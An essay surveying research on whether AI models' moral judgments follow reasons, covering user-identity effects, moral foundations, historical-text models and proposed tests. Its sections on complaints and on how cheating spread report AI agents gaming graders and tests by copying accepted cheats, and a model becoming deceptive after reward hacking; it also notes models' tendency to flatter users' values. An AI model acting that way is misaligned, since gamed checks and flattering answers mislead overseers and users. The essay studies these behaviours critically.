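If a model's moral judgments depended only on reasons, its judgment of lawbreaking shouldn't change with the user's job. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested this in 12,000 conversations with two small models that answer without step-by-step reasoning. In each conversation, a user with one of twenty jobs talked about work for four messages without expressing any moral opinion, then asked the model to rate how wrong a certain act was from 0 to 100.

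The models rated killing near the top of the wrongness scale whatever the user's job, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it 99.5 on average. But their ratings of how wrong it is to break the law differed between jobs, by 36 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and 22 for Gemini. Debt collectors and repossession agents tended to get harsher answers than community organisers.

The asker's job can be relevant, since "breaking the law" may refer to different acts when a debt collector asks. This doesn't explain as easily why GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of depriving someone of pleasure varied by 37 points across jobs. Lobbyists and car salespeople were among those who got the harshest answers. Larger models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

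The reasons models give may also be a poor guide to their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), some models justified their choices in the language of mature moral reasoning, but the choices themselves fitted a less mature stage of moral development. The paper's hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", is that training teaches models little more than how good moral reasoning sounds. However, Haidt thinks people also judge first and find reasons afterwards, so this mismatch doesn't distinguish models from us.

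### Moral judgements without moral lessons

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked whether models need moral training. They took four models that had only been through pretraining and had each one mark about 2,000 everyday moral claims as true or false, without telling it which answers were right. One claim was that it is polite to quit a job without notice. Their method starts with a few random answers, then repeatedly adds and changes answers. It mostly accepts changes that make each answer easier for the model to predict from the others and that remove contradictions.

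All four models' final answers agreed with human judgements at least 81 per cent of the time. On a second set of questions, about whether someone had done something clearly wrong, one model's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent. The method worked less well when models had to compare how pleasant two outcomes were. The smallest Llama model got only 60 per cent of those comparisons right, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

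These models had no moral supervision, but their training data contained a great deal of moral opinion. Looking for coherent answers may only bring out what most of that writing has in common. The same method might produce a coherent defence of slavery if it were applied to a model trained only on Southern newspapers from 1850.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of 14 models. They found that after pretraining alone, concepts such as care and loyalty were already arranged much as they are in human judgement. Further training altered the arrangement. When the researchers strengthened the internal pattern for one concept, the model's moral answers shifted predictably, so these concepts affect what models say.

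Models' moral judgments differ from the average person's, though. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models from six developers and a sample of Americans rated 116 short scenes, such as a teenager chuckling at an amputee or a girl taking the car after her father had forbidden it. On average, the models were harsher than the Americans about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average. For almost every developer, more capable models were further from that average.

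In terms of moral argument theory, most of these models resemble moral liberals, so they might push public opinion further in the direction it has mostly been moving. But Kirgis measured the models' views only once and can't say which stage of training produced them. Their leniency about disloyalty could be a side effect of training models to be honest, since loyalty sometimes requires covering for a friend.

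The harsh ratings of cruelty do not show that a system has empathy, because a system without empathy would give the same ratings if it had learned from people who feel for victims. A better test would be to show a model a victim's account of a practice that its training text presents as harmless, and check whether the account changes its judgement of similar practices.

### Complaints, experience and rewards

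Slaves ran away and rebelled, and their resistance made others reconsider slavery. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that resistance by the victims may not help with the moral questions still to come. Chickens can't organise against their treatment, and people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

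AI systems also get their input mostly from the people who use them. In the study of users' jobs, the debt collector could shift a model's answers, but the debtor couldn't because they weren't in the conversation.

AI systems sometimes object to one another's conduct. The technology site tbreak describes a 2026 Google DeepMind study in which about a hundred AI agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. Once the trick was in the shared library, the group cleared the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents protested by exposing fakes, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part. They had no means of enforcement, so the cheating continued. They also lacked the leverage that freed slaves in Jamaica had from being able to withhold work that planters needed, because the cheating agents could manage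 without them.

Experience changes a model less than it changes a person, because a model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone saves it or trains on it. The closest equivalent to experience is a record of past conduct in the text the model is reading. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), records of good or bad deeds shifted the later moral choices of eight models by up to 15.4 percentage points, mostly towards conduct like that in the record. The effect was statistically clear in five of them. A person who has done wrong may also continue out of habit, but John Newton eventually regretted his years as a captain of slave ships. A test of whether models learn from experience would have to include the deeds' effects on others.

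Training rewards some of a model's outputs over others, which plays a similar part to material incentives for people. According to a summary of the 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a model that learned to cheat for reward in training also got worse on every test of wider misconduct, including deception, though no one had argued that deception was acceptable. This is an extreme form of the reading on which material causes replace argument, since a change in what was rewarded also changed the model's other conduct.

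### How cheating spread between agents

The best evidence on imitation is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

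Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Nobody gave these agents an argument for cheating, so they appear to have copied others rather than been persuaded by reasons.

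Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, so they were not copying blindly. Vaid thinks that acceptance worked as permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. An employee who sees the boss approve a forbidden shortcut learns something about what the boss tolerates, but nothing about whether the shortcut is right. The cheat also showed agents how to pass the test, which would explain why 59 of 172 agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the cheats they saw.

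Agents also responded to something like an argument. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, the number who cheated fell to 18 of 84, from 54 with no messages. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. The honest warning worked much less well when the system had labelled the cheat as accepted: 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label, though the warning was equally good in both cases. Arguments against judicial torture met a similar obstacle while courts relied on confessions.

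Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, although this meant failing the task. The difference between models may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The behaviour that spread was also more like a habit than a value. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The change could last longer if developers trained later models on work that the system had accepted.

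### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published some guidance on how models should handle open moral questions. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to approach ethics without dogma, much as it would an unsolved empirical question, and to stay uncertain between rival theories. But Anthropic also wants Claude to behave conventionally and to treat any conclusion that clashes badly with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to explain the strongest arguments for different positions on contested questions without steering users towards a view, but to be clear that slavery and genocide are wrong.

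A model that followed Anthropic's advice in 1688 could have discussed the Germantown protest against slavery with interest, but it would have been wary of acting on it. Such caution protects people from clever arguments for terrible conclusions, but it would also delay action on a good argument that few people yet accept. But Anthropic also hopes that a model that understands ethics better than people do will try to persuade them.

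Training a model to be harmless by present standards might stop it from questioning those standards. *token and taboo* describes a small test of this, in which five models from Anthropic and OpenAI each tried ten times to name present-day taboos that might deserve questioning. The essayist scored the answers and judged that the models often named real taboos. But they may have been repeating lists from their training data, and naming a taboo is much easier than working out whether it is justified. Current models also tend to go along with the user's apparent values, so a model that explores moral questions when asked may not tend to do so unprompted.

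### Would AI help people aim at the good?

Even an AI system that reasoned well about ethics would improve human values only if people listened to it. In an essay, Forethought considers whether, in fairly good conditions, most people with power would reach the right moral view and try to bring about whatever is best. Someone who helps the poor is trying to do whatever is best only if she would switch to something else on learning that it was better. Forethought is in effect asking whether people's values would change in response to reasons.

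It takes three hopeful arguments seriously:

- **Better reflection.** Much moral disagreement rests on factual mistakes or errors in reasoning, which advanced AI could help people correct.
- **Wealth.** People who are millions of times richer will run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending.
- **Patience.** Altruists may save more than others do, because they care about people in the future, and so come to own more of the world.

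Forethought thinks all three are limited. People who begin with different values may reflect in different directions without error. Today's agreement may only mean that nobody has reflected very far, just as two people who set off from the same spot at an angle of ten degrees are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. People can also choose AI advisers who share their outlook, or ignore advice they dislike. Billionaires now give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn in a year, and some people might always want more, even at the scale of galaxies. Patient people can also pursue bad aims.

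The essay's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view may be so strange that people who learn it have no desire to act on it. If realism is false, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same view. Forethought therefore puts more hope in a minority who aim at the good and bargain with everyone else. For example, this minority might pay others to treat digital minds well, if doing so were only a small burden on them. Threats or a concentration of power could prevent this from working.

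This pessimism concerns a very demanding goal. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, so people would have to agree on a great deal to reach one. Abolition required people to agree about only one practice, slavery, and many did so for different reasons. AI could help people give up factory farming even if it failed to lead them to the best possible future.

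### Machines that learn from the past

Some researchers have tried to make moral change something machines can learn. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI trained on today's opinions would entrench today's mistakes. They trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on each century's writing, using text from 1221 to 2022. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of nine centuries, and the researchers scored the models' values on 19 dimensions. *ProgressGym* then tests whether an AI system can keep up with these values as they change, predict later ones, or influence the simulated people without holding back their progress.

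The early results differ by training method. With one common method, projecting past changes along a curve predicted later values better than following current ones, by 29.5 points to 23.3. With another, following current values did better, by 31.7 points to 30.1. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The models they used to represent past periods also reflected historical trends only to a limited extent, perhaps because the underlying model, Llama 3, had already learned from modern text.

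A more basic problem is that the scoring treats whatever values came later as progress. Qiu and colleagues did this to avoid assuming which direction is better. But if history had drifted towards more slavery, a system that predicted this would have scored well.

Other researchers avoid modern text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026) presents a model trained only on writing published before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several others with cut-off dates as early as 1875. Such models reproduce the moral views of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text written before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral prompt, wrote a birth notice. The classical Chinese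 model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) also reproduces old views about women, ethnic groups and social rank.

These results suggest that today's models have modern values largely because they learned from modern text. But a model trained on old text is an imperfect guide to the past. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, so its training data must have included some later writing. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model can't establish what people of the time believed, and most people in the past published nothing.

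### Telling the process from its results

Historical models would be more useful for finding out whether a machine can change its values for good reasons. Researchers could train a model on text from before 1700, remove the few early attacks on slavery, and check that it accepts the practice. They could then give some copies of the model the material later reformers had, such as former slaves' accounts of the voyage and the Quakers' arguments. Other copies would read equally fluent but bad arguments for enslaving more people, such as Cartwright's claim that wanting to escape is a disease.

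Suppose 60 of 100 copies of a model turn against slavery after reading good arguments, and 55 of 100 come to favour expanding it after reading bad ones. The model would be easy to persuade, but the quality of the argument would have made little difference. If the figures were 60 and 10, the model would be sensitive to the quality of arguments, which people needed to be in order to change their values. The new view should also hold when a planter is asking, and extend to serfdom without prompting. A model that had only copied a conclusion would not be expected to pass these two tests.

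Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1700 than from before 1931, so the model might fail because it is too weak to follow the arguments. Among present-day models, the most telling observation would be of a model that reached a moral view that was rare in its training text and that its developer hadn't rewarded, and then persuaded people who had checked its argument and had nothing to gain by agreeing.

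Many people would fail such tests too, even in societies that track reasons, so it makes sense to also test groups of agents. Researchers could adapt Vaid's networks by having the agents follow a harmful practice that their instructions allow, rather than break a rule, and having one agent argue against it. They could then see whether a good argument spreads further than a bad one, and whether the change lasts when new agents take over.
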